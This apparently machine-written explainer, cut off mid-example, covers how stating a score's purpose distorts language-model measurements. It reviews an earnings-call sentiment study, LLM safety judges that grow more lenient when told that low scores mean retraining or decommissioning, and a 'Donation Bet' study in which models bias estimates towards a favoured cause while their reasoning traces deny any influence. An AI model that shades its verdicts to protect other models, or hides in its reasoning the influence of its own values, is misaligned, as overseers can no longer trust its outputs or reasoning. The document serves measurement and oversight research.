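# Controlling what a language model knows about the purpose of its output

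## What a language model conditions on when it scores a text

Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as measuring instruments. The model reads a text and returns a number or a label, which the researcher uses in an analysis. In a standard example from finance, a researcher gives a model the transcript of an earnings call, where a listed company's managers talk to investors each quarter. The researcher asks the model to rate the company's business sentiment from −1 to 1, then tests whether companies with higher scores go on to earn higher stock returns.

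The score here is an intermediate measure. It should describe the earnings call and be the same whether the researcher uses it to predict returns, uses it to study managers' vocabulary, or does nothing with it. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested this in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a working paper circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in April. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from January 2022 to December 2024 under two prompts. Both prompts contained the company's ticker symbol, the last day of the month in question, the output format and the transcript. The "goal-aware" prompt also included a sentence disclosing the downstream use, meaning what will happen to the output after the model has produced it. This sentence said that the score would serve as an explanatory variable in a regression to predict that month's stock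 returns. The "goal-blind" prompt left it out. The extra sentence made the scores better predictors of returns, but only for months before the model's training data ended.

A remark about a later regression can change the score a language model gives the tone of a call. How it does so depends on what goes into the model's computation.

### From transcript to number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. In the earnings-call case the answer is a tiny data record with a single field, holding a number such as 0.3. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the process in its standard form:

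$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Y is the output, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before y_t. The score otherwise depends only on the context, C, and the model's weights, θ.

The weights are numbers that a developer sets during training. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, and they come to store much of what that text reports. For a large listed company, this can include years of news and share prices. Later, people rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the kind of response that earns high ratings. The weights are then fixed, and scoring a transcript does not change them. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain nothing. For the model in this case, it is October 1, 2023,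 according to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-4o mini*.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling" from a model. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. GPT-4o-mini's is 128,000 tokens, so a transcript fits easily with plenty of room left over. The context usually also includes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before anything the user types. It includes earlier conversation too, because chat software sends the previous messages and replies along with each new message. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the whole request towards the limit: the system prompt, every message, tool results, documents and tool definitions.

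A chat model keeps no memory of the last exchange, and each call starts from the weights and the tokens in the request. As Anthropic explains, the transformer architecture lets every token attend to every other token in the context, so a remark about share prices at the start of the request can influence a number that the model produces thousands of tokens later, after the transcript.

### The score as a function of six things

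Sorting the inputs by where they come from gives a compact notation:

$$s = f_w(x, c, h, m, r)$$

- s is the score.
- x is the text to score, here the transcript.
- c is the instructions, including any system prompt.
- h is the conversation history.
- m is persistent memory: information that a product stores about a user or project and inserts into later sessions.
- r is material from tools or other models, such as search results, files, tool descriptions or another model's summary.
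- w is the weights.

Together, x, c, h, m, r and w make up the information set: everything that can influence the output on a given call. (Where the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same inputs can produce different scores. A comparison then needs many texts or repeated runs.)

Mei and colleagues divide the context in much the same way, into instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the current state of the user or system, and the immediate request. They contrast this with the older habit of treating the context as one fixed string. They aim to assemble the context that maximises the expected quality of the output, and would choose retrieved knowledge by how much information it carries about the right answer. A measurement can instead require leaving such information out. For example, if the market's first reaction to a call would make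 the score a better predictor of returns, an engineer building a forecasting system would want it in the context, but a researcher who wants to know what the call itself conveys has to keep it out.

Cao and colleagues write the ideal score as s = E[θ | x], the expected value of the company's underlying sentiment θ (not the model's weights) given the transcript x. In terms of f_w, this amounts to hoping that h, m and r make no difference once c has defined "sentiment". They argue that when the context reveals that the score will be used to predict returns, the output shifts towards a compromise between fidelity to sentiment and covariance with returns. They attribute this shift to the rating stage of training, where people reward responses that suit the user's stated purpose, so the intended use affects what counts as a good answer. This is plausible, but they did not test the training step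 itself. Their formula also omits w, although the weights supply the probability distribution that the expectation requires. Even a score that depends on nothing in the context except the transcript can therefore reflect what the training data contained about the company.

### What a change of wording reaches

If the researcher deletes the sentence about the regression, only the instructions change, from c to c′, and the score becomes f_w(x, c′, h, m, r). A question at the start of the chat about whether sentiment predicts returns would still be in h, a note stored by the product that this user builds trading signals would still be in m, and a brief from another model that mentions the regression would still be in r. Cao and colleagues tested h by putting one short exchange about sentiment scores and returns before the goal-blind prompt, and the effect was about as large as that of the explicit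 sentence.

A firmer instruction, such as "Ignore the earlier conversation", changes c but leaves h as an input. It may well reduce the influence of h on the score, but the researcher has to check how much remains.

In the same paper, Cao and colleagues warn that once a model has encountered an objective, its later outputs depend partly on that objective, and that a model's internal representations "cannot be selectively erased without retraining". This seems to conflate two things that the notation separates. An objective that came up in conversation is in h, or perhaps in m, and both are text that whoever controls the software can leave out of the next call. The claim about retraining applies to w, which the conversation never changed.

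### What the score is for, and what happened later

Two kinds of unwanted information can affect a score. The first is the purpose, or downstream use, of the score. If information about that purpose changes the model's output, whether someone stated it or the model inferred it, this is called purpose leakage. The second is the outcome, meaning what happened after the date the score is meant to describe. A score that draws on these later events has look-ahead bias.

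First Republic Bank, an example from Cao and colleagues, illustrates the outcome problem. On the bank's call of April 24, 2023, managers reported heavy deposit outflows but also stabilisation since late March. The US deposit insurer seized the bank on May 1. A researcher measuring sentiment for April wants to score what the managers conveyed on the call. GPT-4o-mini's training data run five months past the seizure, so the score could reflect the seizure even if the context doesn't mention it. The goal-blind prompt contains the ticker and the date, which may be enough for the model to link the transcript to anything it learned about the bank's failure.

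In principle, either kind of information can come in through any of the six inputs. The entries below illustrate the earnings-call case and are not findings.

| Input | How the purpose could enter | How an outcome could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, the text | A vendor's header that advertises the transcript as trading data | An editor's note from after the event |
| c, the instructions | A sentence about the regression | A request to score "the last call before the collapse" |
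| h, the history | An earlier question about predicting returns | An earlier discussion of the bank's failure |
| m, the memory | A stored note that the user builds trading models | A stored summary of last month's results |
| r, tools and other models | A column heading such as "next_month_return" | A search result dated after the call |
| w, the weights | A learned association between this type of prompt and its usual use | News and prices in the training data |

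A researcher's plans for a set of scores are private and will rarely appear in training data, so the model usually has to get them from the context. The cue can be slight. Anthropic points out that an agent (a model using tools in a loop) can use folder structures and file names as signals, and that "naming conventions hint at purpose". A bank failure, by contrast, is a public event reported in thousands of documents, so information about it is often already encoded in the model's weights before the researcher writes a prompt.

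The context c and the weights w need different controls. People assemble the context, or write the software that does, so they can leave the purpose out and keep a record of what went in. Nobody can remove from the weights what the model learned about a particular date, such as May 1, 2023. The researcher can instead choose texts that postdate the cutoff, choose a model with an earlier cutoff, or try to hide which company the text is about. Starting a new session doesn't remove outcomes from w, and sampling only recent calls leaves any goal-aware sentence in c. Both sources can also contribute to the same effect. In the earnings-call experiment, the purpose came from c, and the pattern around the cutoff suggests that w supplied the returns that made it useful.

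Developers do not always give a single sharp cutoff date, so relying on one takes some care. For a Claude model released in November 2025, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025. A researcher who used the May date would treat three months of data that may carry look-ahead bias as clean. Google gives only a month, January 2025, for Gemini 2.5, and Cao and colleagues used January 1 when they repeated their analysis with that model. A newer model's cutoff can fall after the whole sample. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, so a study with a sample from 2022 to 2024 would need newer calls to compare results before and after that model's cutoff.

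### The same problem with human subjects

Psychologists described purpose leakage decades ago. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that volunteers want to be good subjects, so they try to work out what a study is about and tend to behave in ways that support its hypothesis. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis the "demand characteristics" of the experiment. They include campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure itself. If a test comes both before and after a treatment, for example, any student can guess that the experimenter expects a change. In one study, his group kept people for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, conditions that involved very little sensory deprivation. Some had signed release forms and had a panic button within reach, while ten others had no button and were told they were controls.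 The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, which suggests that the trappings produced part of the effect researchers had credited to sensory deprivation. The usual defence is blinding, which means not telling subjects the hypothesis, or not telling the experimenter which group each subject is in. Orne thought blinding was useful but imperfect, because students knew that psychologists hide their purposes and guessed anyway, and patients on a placebo could notice that they lacked the side effects others had. He concluded that experimenters cannot eliminate demand characteristics and should instead measure their effect, for example by asking subjects what they thought the study was about.

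A goal-blind prompt is blinding of this kind and has the same weakness, because it withholds the statement of the goal but leaves the other cues in place. The comparison is imperfect, since Orne's explanation depends on the volunteer's stake in the study, whereas Cao and colleagues say that their mechanism requires no intent. Researchers with access to the software can also start a model with an empty history, but Orne could not make students forget the campus rumours.

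### The proposal: control the information set

Cao and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Orne's. They argue that removing the explicit statement of purpose is not enough, because models also infer objectives from the structure of prompts, earlier interactions and the pipelines that evaluate their output, and these inferences can persist through memory and exchanges between agents. They conclude that whoever designs the measurement should control "the information set on which the model conditions" rather than focus on the wording of a single prompt. They had already called for constraining the "informational environment" in the February 2026 version of their paper, when the evidence came from adding a single sentence to the instructions. In the April version, they added the conversation-history test and a test of an instruction to audit the score for hindsight.

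They use the term "information set" slightly inconsistently. In an appendix, they describe their experiment as holding the information set constant while varying only the disclosure of purpose, which makes sense if the term covers only data about outcomes. But the proposal needs a broader sense of the term, in which the disclosure sentence is itself part of the information set.

The working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, proposes restricting contextual information, isolating intermediate tasks from downstream objectives, and requiring validation on out-of-sample data. It does not specify which parts of a context to remove, or how to isolate a scoring step that shares files and memory with the rest of a project. It also does not compare scores from a pipeline that has these safeguards with scores from an ordinary one. Its experiments changed the instructions or the conversation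 history, but did not vary persistent memory or material from tools and other models.

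## What stating the purpose does to a model's scores

Because a company's true business sentiment can't be observed, Cao and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini's scores predict stock returns, and whether the sentence about the regression makes them predict better. For each month, they had the model use both prompts to score each company's latest earnings call available at the end of the previous month, then compared the scores with that month's stock returns. The model's knowledge cutoff of October 1, 2023 divides their sample into about 21 months that the training data cover and 15 that they do not.

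The training cutoff helps separate two explanations for the improvement. If the sentence makes the model read transcripts better, the improvement should continue after the cutoff. If it leads the model to use what it learned about past returns in training, the improvement should end at the cutoff.

### Portfolios sorted by score

Each month, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies by score and divided them into five equal groups. They then calculated the return on a portfolio that buys the highest-scoring fifth and sells short the lowest-scoring fifth. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and gains if the price falls.) This return, called the spread, is the difference between the two groups' returns. If the scores were unrelated to returns, the spread would be near zero.

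Before the cutoff, the average spread was 1.069% a month for the goal-blind scores and 1.552% for the goal-aware scores. The difference of 0.483 percentage points a month, or nearly 6 points a year, is large for one sentence in a prompt. After the cutoff, the spreads were 2.239% and 2.269%, a difference of 0.030 points.

The goal-aware prompt's early advantage came entirely from the highest-scoring companies. The top fifth earned 0.661% a month under the goal-aware prompt and 0.095% under the goal-blind one. The bottom fifth lost 0.891% a month under the goal-aware prompt and 0.974% under the goal-blind one, so the goal-aware prompt was, if anything, slightly worse at identifying losers. Cao and colleagues don't comment on this, although their main example is a bank that failed.

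The significance tests for these spreads are one-sided, so only a goal-aware advantage counts as evidence. The 0.483-point difference is significant at the 5% level, but its p-value on a two-sided test could be as high as 0.10. Both spreads were also larger after the cutoff, when the model had no later returns to remember, than before it. Market conditions or luck affect the size of a spread, so the informative comparison is between the two prompts in the same months.

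### The regression on Diff

A regression uses all the companies rather than the two extreme fifths. Because the raw scores have no natural scale, Cao and colleagues first turned each one into a percentile among all companies that month. They then estimated

$$R_{i,t} = \beta_{1,t}\,\text{Score}_{i,t-1}\,\text{Pre}_t + \beta_{2,t}\,\text{Score}_{i,t-1}\,\text{Post}_t + \beta_{3,t}\,\text{Diff}_{i,t-1}\,\text{Pre}_t + \beta_{4,t}\,\text{Diff}_{i,t-1}\,\text{Post}_t + \alpha_t + \epsilon_{i,t}$$

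R is company i's return in month t minus the risk-free rate. Score is the company's goal-blind percentile, and Diff is its goal-aware percentile minus its goal-blind one. Pre equals one before the cutoff and zero after it, and Post is the reverse. The term α accounts for whatever moved all shares that month, and ε is the error.

Suppose a company ranks at the 60th percentile under the goal-blind prompt and at the 75th under the goal-aware one, so its Diff is 15 points. The slope on Diff measures whether companies that the extra sentence moved up later earned more than companies with the same goal-blind score whose rank didn't change. They did before the cutoff, when the slope was 0.682, but not after it, when the slope was 0.000.

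Rearranging the equation makes this easier to interpret. Writing S for the goal-blind percentile and S* for the goal-aware one,

$$\beta_1 S + \beta_3 (S^* - S) = (\beta_1 - \beta_3)\,S + \beta_3 S^*$$

The goal-blind slope before the cutoff was 1.279, so the best forecast using both scores would have had weights of about 0.60 on the goal-blind score and 0.68 on the goal-aware one. After the cutoff, the weights were 1.27 and zero, so adding the goal-aware score did not improve the forecast.

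The table lists the main slopes from the regressions with the fewest control variables. The last column gives the p-value for the hypothesis that the slope was the same before and after the cutoff.

| Slope | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p-value for equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, returns: goal-blind score | 1.279 | 1.273 | 0.993 |
| GPT-4o-mini, returns: Diff | 0.682 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
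| GPT-4o-mini, earnings: goal-blind score | −0.457 | −0.117 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o-mini, earnings: Diff | −0.188 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5, returns: goal-blind score | 1.422 | 0.931 | 0.472 |
| Gemini 2.5, returns: Diff | 0.849 | −0.016 | 0.047 |

The return regression for GPT-4o-mini has 16,758 observations, but that number overstates the evidence. The method, which Fama and MacBeth introduced in 1973, runs a separate regression for each month and averages the slopes, so its precision depends on having many months. There are about 21 monthly slopes before the cutoff and 15 after it. Given the standard errors, the true fall in the Diff slope could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.35, and the post-cutoff slope could be as high as about 0.3. Adding company size and the ratio of book value to market value as controls hardly changes the result (slopes of 0.724 before the cutoff and 0.040 after,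 p = 0.048). The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The goal-blind scores had nearly identical slopes before and after the cutoff. If they had drawn on remembered returns, they should have predicted better before it. Deleting the sentence that stated the purpose may therefore have been enough to keep those memories out of the scores, in a new request that held only the prompt and the transcript. The evidence is weaker than the near-identical slopes suggest, because with so few months the test would probably miss even a large difference between them.

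A Diff slope of zero also doesn't show how far the scores moved. Cao and colleagues report how well Diff predicts returns, but not how large it typically was in either period. The sentence could have kept shifting the scores after the cutoff in ways unrelated to returns, which would still matter to a researcher using the scores to describe the calls.

### Forecasting month by month

Cao and colleagues also ran an exercise closer to what an investor would do. For each month they fitted a regression on all the earlier months and used it to forecast each company's return. They compared the squared error of the forecast ŷ with that of a simple historical average ȳ:

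$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{(\bar{y} - y)^2}$$

A positive value means the forecast beat the average. After the cutoff, the goal-aware forecasts got worse by 0.058 relative to the goal-blind ones, and in the monthly plot they drop below the goal-blind ones. One would expect this if the goal-aware scores contained hindsight in the earlier months. The regression would give these scores too much weight, then apply the same weight to later months, when they contained no hindsight.

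The size of this estimate is uncertain. When a company's return is close to the historical average, the denominator is almost zero and the measure can become hugely negative. In the equivalent exercise for earnings, the coefficient is −5.370 for a measure that can never exceed 1, so a few extreme cases may dominate that coefficient. The standard errors are also probably too small, because they account for repeated observations of the same company but not for events that affect many companies in the same month.

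Cao and colleagues compare the pattern to p-hacking, where a researcher tries many specifications and reports one that gives a significant result. The usual remedies, registering the analysis in advance and correcting for the number of tests, would not help here because the researcher runs only one test and the scores are already inflated.

### Competition scores and earnings

In a second task, the model read the same kind of transcript and rated the competitive pressure on the company in the coming quarter, again from −1 to 1. The goal-aware prompt stated that the score would help predict earnings. Stronger competition should go with lower earnings per share, so the expected slopes are negative.

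The Diff slope was −0.188 before the cutoff and 0.056 after it. With the goal-aware prompt, the model gave higher competition scores to companies that later reported weaker earnings, but only in quarters that the training data cover. This matches the result for returns, although the sample has only about seven quarters before the cutoff and five after it.

The goal-blind scores are more worrying. Cao and colleagues expected the goal-blind slopes to be similar on both sides of the cutoff, because knowledge of the future should not matter to a model that has not learned the purpose. This held for returns, but for earnings the goal-blind slope shrank by about three quarters, from −0.457 to −0.117, a larger change than in the Diff slope. With a fuller set of controls, it went from −0.367 to −0.112 (p = 0.132).

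With so few quarters, this could easily be noise. The link between competition and earnings might also have weakened for unrelated reasons. But the same pattern would appear if the goal-blind scores already reflected some knowledge of the companies' later earnings. In that case, deleting the sentence would remove only part of the distortion. The rest would be look-ahead bias, which can occur without a stated purpose.

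### The Gemini replication

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Cao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini. For the April version, they repeated the analysis with Google's Gemini 2.5 and found a Diff slope of 0.849 before the model's cutoff and −0.016 after it.

Testing a second model with a different cutoff helps show whether the training cutoff causes the break at October 2023. The break might have another cause, since the stock market fell in 2022 and rose strongly in 2024. If the cutoff is the cause, Gemini's break should come at January 2025.

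The sample as they describe it ends in December 2024, which leaves no months after Gemini's cutoff. They presumably used later data or a different cutoff, but they do not say which. The Gemini regression has about 1,000 more observations than the main GPT one, or roughly two months' worth, but another of their GPT regressions has almost as many, so the count doesn't show which they did. If the post-cutoff period is only a month or two long, its slope means very little.

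The pre-cutoff slope may be more useful. If Gemini's early period runs to the end of 2024, it includes the 15 months in which GPT-4o-mini's Diff slope was zero. A slope of 0.849 over the whole period would then fit the view that each model's advantage lasts until its own training data ends. Gemini's slope for those 15 months alone would test this much better, and Cao and colleagues should already have the scores to calculate it.

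### Why one sentence might matter

Cao and colleagues compare a goal-aware model to a human assistant who summarises job interviews. An assistant who knows that the summaries will be used to evaluate the recruiting process may play up the strengths of candidates who received offers, without intending to deceive. Cao and colleagues argue that the model makes a similar compromise between sentiment and returns, which they call a joint objective.

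They leave the joint objective in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let θ be the company's underlying sentiment, y its return, ȳ the average return, x the transcript and w the model's weights. Suppose the model behaves as if it chose the score s that minimises

$$E[(s-\theta)^2 \mid x, w] - 2\lambda\, s\,\big(E[y \mid x, w] - \bar{y}\big)$$

where λ is how strongly the output responds to the stated use. Setting the derivative to zero gives

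$$s = E[\theta \mid x, w] + \lambda\,\big(E[y \mid x, w] - \bar{y}\big)$$

The score is the sentiment estimate plus λ times the model's implicit forecast of the return. λ is zero under the goal-blind prompt and positive under the goal-aware prompt, so Diff, the goal-aware score minus the goal-blind score, equals the second term before the conversion to percentiles. For months before the cutoff, the forecast can include returns the model has in effect already seen. For later months it contains only what the model can guess from the transcript and general knowledge, which may add no predictive power once the regression includes the sentiment estimate. This reproduces the observed pattern. It also implies that the goal-aware prompt still shifts the scores after the cutoff, since λ has not changed.

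Another possible explanation is that the wording of the goal-aware sentence, rather than the purpose it states, changes the scores. The sentence mentions the "monthly stock returns ending on" a particular date. Naming the variable and the period might be enough to make a model retrieve associated facts. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding a sentence that mentions the same returns but gives the score another use, or one that states an unrelated purpose, such as a study of managers' vocabulary. Cao and colleagues ran neither control. In their conversation-history test, an exchange about sentiment and returns had a similar effect without any stated use, but that result fits both explanations. A researcher would leave the goal-aware sentence out in either case.

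The link that Cao and colleagues draw to the rating stage of training is even more speculative, and nothing in their tables distinguishes this origin from others. Researchers could test it by comparing a model before and after that stage, which is possible when developers publish both versions.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, makes the general idea more plausible. It argues that asking a model for accuracy encourages it to fill in labels from memory unless the prompt ties accuracy to evidence in the document. Such labels tend to be true of the person named, so checking their accuracy will not reveal that they came from memory. Similarly, goal-aware scores look better precisely when a researcher judges them by how well they predict returns.

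*JANUS* (2026) compares what 12 models wrote from favourable and adverse facts with and without a communication goal. With a goal, the models included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones, compared with over 99% of each without it. The goal mostly changed the framing and order of the facts, and the order changed in the same direction for all 12 models. A check that every fact is present would have missed this effect. The result supports the joint-objective account only indirectly, because a communication goal is part of a writing task, unlike a later regression, which is not part of a scoring task.

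### Judges that know what their verdicts will cause

A model's training data may include past stock returns, so look-ahead bias can affect its predictions of them. Whether an answer is safe has no later outcome that could appear in the data, so if stating a consequence changes the model's safety verdict, look-ahead bias is not the explanation.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLM judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. They assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which cover harmful requests, and MT-Bench, which covers general quality. Each response was a good answer, a subtly harmful or flawed one, a refusal or an overtly harmful answer. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled every response safe or unsafe under each of four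 system prompts, for a nominal total of 18,240 judgments.

The baseline system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added a short note, headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", with one sentence on the consequences of the scores. Models with low scores would be retrained in the retraining condition and permanently removed in the decommissioning condition. In the deployment condition, models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues expected the two threats to make the judges more lenient and the prospect of wide deployment to make them stricter.

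The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was for DeepSeek-R1 on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment note, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150. This is the opposite of the predicted direction. (In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to the threat of decommissioning, but under that note the figure was 30.8%.)

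They conclude that the judges are systematically lenient, because 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and condition show a shift at or below zero. Counting zeros as lenient favors their conclusion. Their full tables show 46 negative shifts, 10 zeros and 16 positive ones, which makes 56 at or below zero, not 58. Without the zeros, 46 of 62 shifts are negative, which is still far from an even split. But their significance test assumes that the 72 results are independent, and they aren't, because each baseline serves as the comparison for three of them. A baseline that happened to come out high would make the judge look lenient in all three conditions.

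The effect is also concentrated in one benchmark. On HarmBench, 30 of 36 shifts are negative, compared with only 16 on WildGuard, where 13 are positive. DeepSeek-R1 became stricter on all four kinds of WildGuard response under the deployment note. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but averaging the entries in their full tables gives −0.3 to −2.6. On MT-Bench, which they leave out of the averages, all three judges flagged refusals as unsafe more often under every note.

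Greater leniency can reduce some errors. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of the good HarmBench answers as unsafe at baseline and 7.3% under each note. Because the baseline prompt had no added text, we can't tell whether the stated consequences caused the shift. Any official-sounding note about a safety programme might have had the same effect. This is more likely because threats and rewards both increased leniency. A neutral note of the same length would have been a useful control.

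Still, verdicts on identical text did change with the note, and the largest individual results are statistically significant in a test on paired verdicts. On the ambiguous HarmBench responses, every judge became more lenient under every note, by 2.3 to 9.8 points. This suggests that notes of this kind can sway a judge on borderline material, by amounts that vary a good deal with the benchmark.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for any sign of the note and found none in what they report as 4,560 judgments. They infer that the note acts below the level of explicit reasoning, so reading what the model writes could not reveal it.

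Their detector was a list of keywords, including "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users", "consequence" and "production". It would miss a trace that mentioned high stakes in other words. The complete absence of hits is also suspicious, because many of the responses concern dangerous or illegal activities, and one would expect "consequence" or "production" to appear by chance in thousands of traces about them. They report no check that the detector fires when it should. The table for DeepSeek-R1 adds up to about 3,460 judgments, and only 64 come from MT-Bench. The zero may be correct, but it needs to be confirmed with a better detector.

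### The Donation Bet

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of whether a stated consequence changes a model's estimate. Value leakage here means that a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In the Donation Bet task, the user asks for the most accurate point estimate of a quantity that nobody has looked up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes or the number of left turns on the road from Lisbon to Singapore. The user also mentions a bet with a friend, under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a given threshold and to a bad one otherwise.

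The threshold is the median of the model's own answers to the same question without the bet. In a second version of the prompt, Betley and colleagues swapped the two causes and kept the threshold. An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time on average, and any tendency to drift towards the threshold, or always upwards, would cancel out between the two versions. They asked nine questions and collected 100 answers per question and version, which makes 1,800 per model. With p as the share of answers on the good side, they define

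$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

so that 0 means no influence and 1 means that every answer landed on the good side.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their answers were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the frontier models at 0.16, or 58%. All four models are much newer and more capable than GPT-4o-mini or the judges that Gupta and colleagues used, so the sensitivity has not disappeared as models have improved. Across model families, though, Betley and colleagues generally saw less bias in more recent models.

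This result also matters for the earnings calls, because it shows that stating a use can distort a measure even when the model has no remembered outcome to draw on. The training data contains no outcome that shows which estimate of giraffe spots is right, so look-ahead bias can't explain why the estimates changed. Betley and colleagues detected the change because they compared the answers directly. A test like the post-cutoff regression on Diff could have missed it, because that test only detects changes that predict some outcome.

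The reasoning traces suggest that the estimates move as the model revises its assumptions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an estimate below 40 million to secure the good donation. Its first estimate was 54 million spots. It then lowered the assumed number of spots per giraffe, which brought the estimate down to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Each assumption was defensible on its own, and the model repeatedly described its estimate as honest. The traces of Claude Opus 4.7 show the same drift on average, upwards when a high answer helped the good cause and downwards when a low one did.

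A bet with moral stakes is very different from a note about a regression, and a sceptic could call the bet a manipulation attempt. Betley and colleagues tried other framings, and the bias persisted when they named UNICEF as the good cause or removed the bad one. It was at or near its highest when the only stake was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend picked the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. So the consequence doesn't have to be charitable, but in all of these versions one outcome is plausibly better than the other. The task therefore doesn't directly test a neutral statement of use, such as "this estimate will go into a table".

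The differences between companies' models also need careful interpretation. Betley and colleagues developed the task mainly on Claude models, so they may have selected prompts that affect Claude. A low score could mean a model resists the influence, or just that it has no strong preference about the donation.

The researchers used a language model instead of a keyword list to sort the traces into those that contained an admission that the bet affected the estimate, those that raised the possibility, those that left it out and those that contained a denial. No single answer can be shown to be biased, so the researchers calculated what share of answers must have been biased to produce the overall shift, then filled that share with the most candid traces first. Even with this method, which favours the models, a large part of the bias in Claude models fell on traces that contained a denial of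 any influence. Traces from Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often contained an admission of aiming for the good cause.

A keyword search for the bet would have found it in many of the Claude traces, usually next to a statement that the model would ignore it. An auditor would learn that the cue was present but would be wrong to believe that statement. Most of the traces from closed models were summaries produced by the developer's software, and these contained admissions of bias more often than the original reasoning did. When Betley and colleagues examined the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 on this task, the classifier found no admission of bias in any trace.

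## How models infer a purpose nobody has stated

Even without the sentence about the regression, the earnings-call prompt has a distinctive form. It includes the company's ticker, a request for sentiment "for the month ending on" a given date, and a requirement for "a precise numerical answer" in a data record. People who write prompts like this usually want to match the answers with other monthly data, which for listed companies often means share returns. The date is odd to include if the aim is only to describe the call. For a call in late April, for example, the month specified in the prompt ends on May 31.

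Cao and colleagues warn that a model can form a "cumulative belief" about how someone will use its outputs. Their experiment can't show how much the ticker, the date and the format contribute to such a belief, because both of their prompts contain all three.

### Purpose as a hidden variable

One way to describe this kind of inference is to treat the purpose as a hidden variable, g, that the model has to estimate from the prompt:

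$$p(s \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{g} p(s \mid \text{prompt}, g)\; p(g \mid \text{prompt})$$

"Prompt" here means everything in the context, including conversation history and stored memory. The sum runs over possible purposes, such as predicting returns or studying managers' vocabulary. p(g | prompt) is the weight the model in effect gives to purpose g, and p(s | prompt, g) is the distribution of scores it would produce if all the weight were on g.

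Suppose there are only two possibilities, return prediction (R) and everything else. The average score is then

$$E[s \mid \text{prompt}] = \mu_0 + p(R \mid \text{prompt})\,(\mu_R - \mu_0)$$

where μ_R is the average score if the model were sure that the purpose was return prediction, and μ_0 is the average if it were sure that it wasn't. Purpose leakage is the second term. It is large only if the model gives real weight to the purpose and the purpose would also change the score.

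The formula holds for any hidden variable by probability theory alone. The empirical claim is that a model behaves as if it carried out the two steps, so adding or removing a cue shifts the scores as the weights predict.

This idea comes from research on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the next token well, a model in pretraining has to infer a hidden concept common to the whole document. Given a prompt with several examples, it can infer the concept they share and continue accordingly. Xie and colleagues trained two kinds of network on a small synthetic dataset with this structure, and both learned in context.

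*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) writes the general form as p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x), where x is the prompt, y the output and c the concept. In this form, the prompt affects the output only through the concept. A scoring model also needs the transcript itself, so the formula above keeps the prompt in both terms. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations.

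The account describes how models behave, but the mechanism has not been established. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two challenges for it, which are explaining how a model acquires the concepts in pretraining and how it identifies the right one from the examples in a prompt. The account covers how a model infers which task a prompt sets, so applying it to how the answer will be used is a further assumption. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o-mini computes anything like a probability for each possible use of a score.

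### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a request to score a transcript is for return prediction, before it reads any cues. Each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the cue appears in prompts written for return prediction than in prompts written for something else. The ratio is 100 for the explicit sentence about the regression, 6 for a ticker with a month-end date and 2 for a numeric output format.

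| Cues left in the prompt | Odds of return prediction | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence, ticker and date, numeric format | 1/9 × 100 × 6 × 2 = 133 | 99% |
| Ticker and date, numeric format | 1/9 × 6 × 2 = 1.33 | 57% |
| Numeric format only | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 | 18% |

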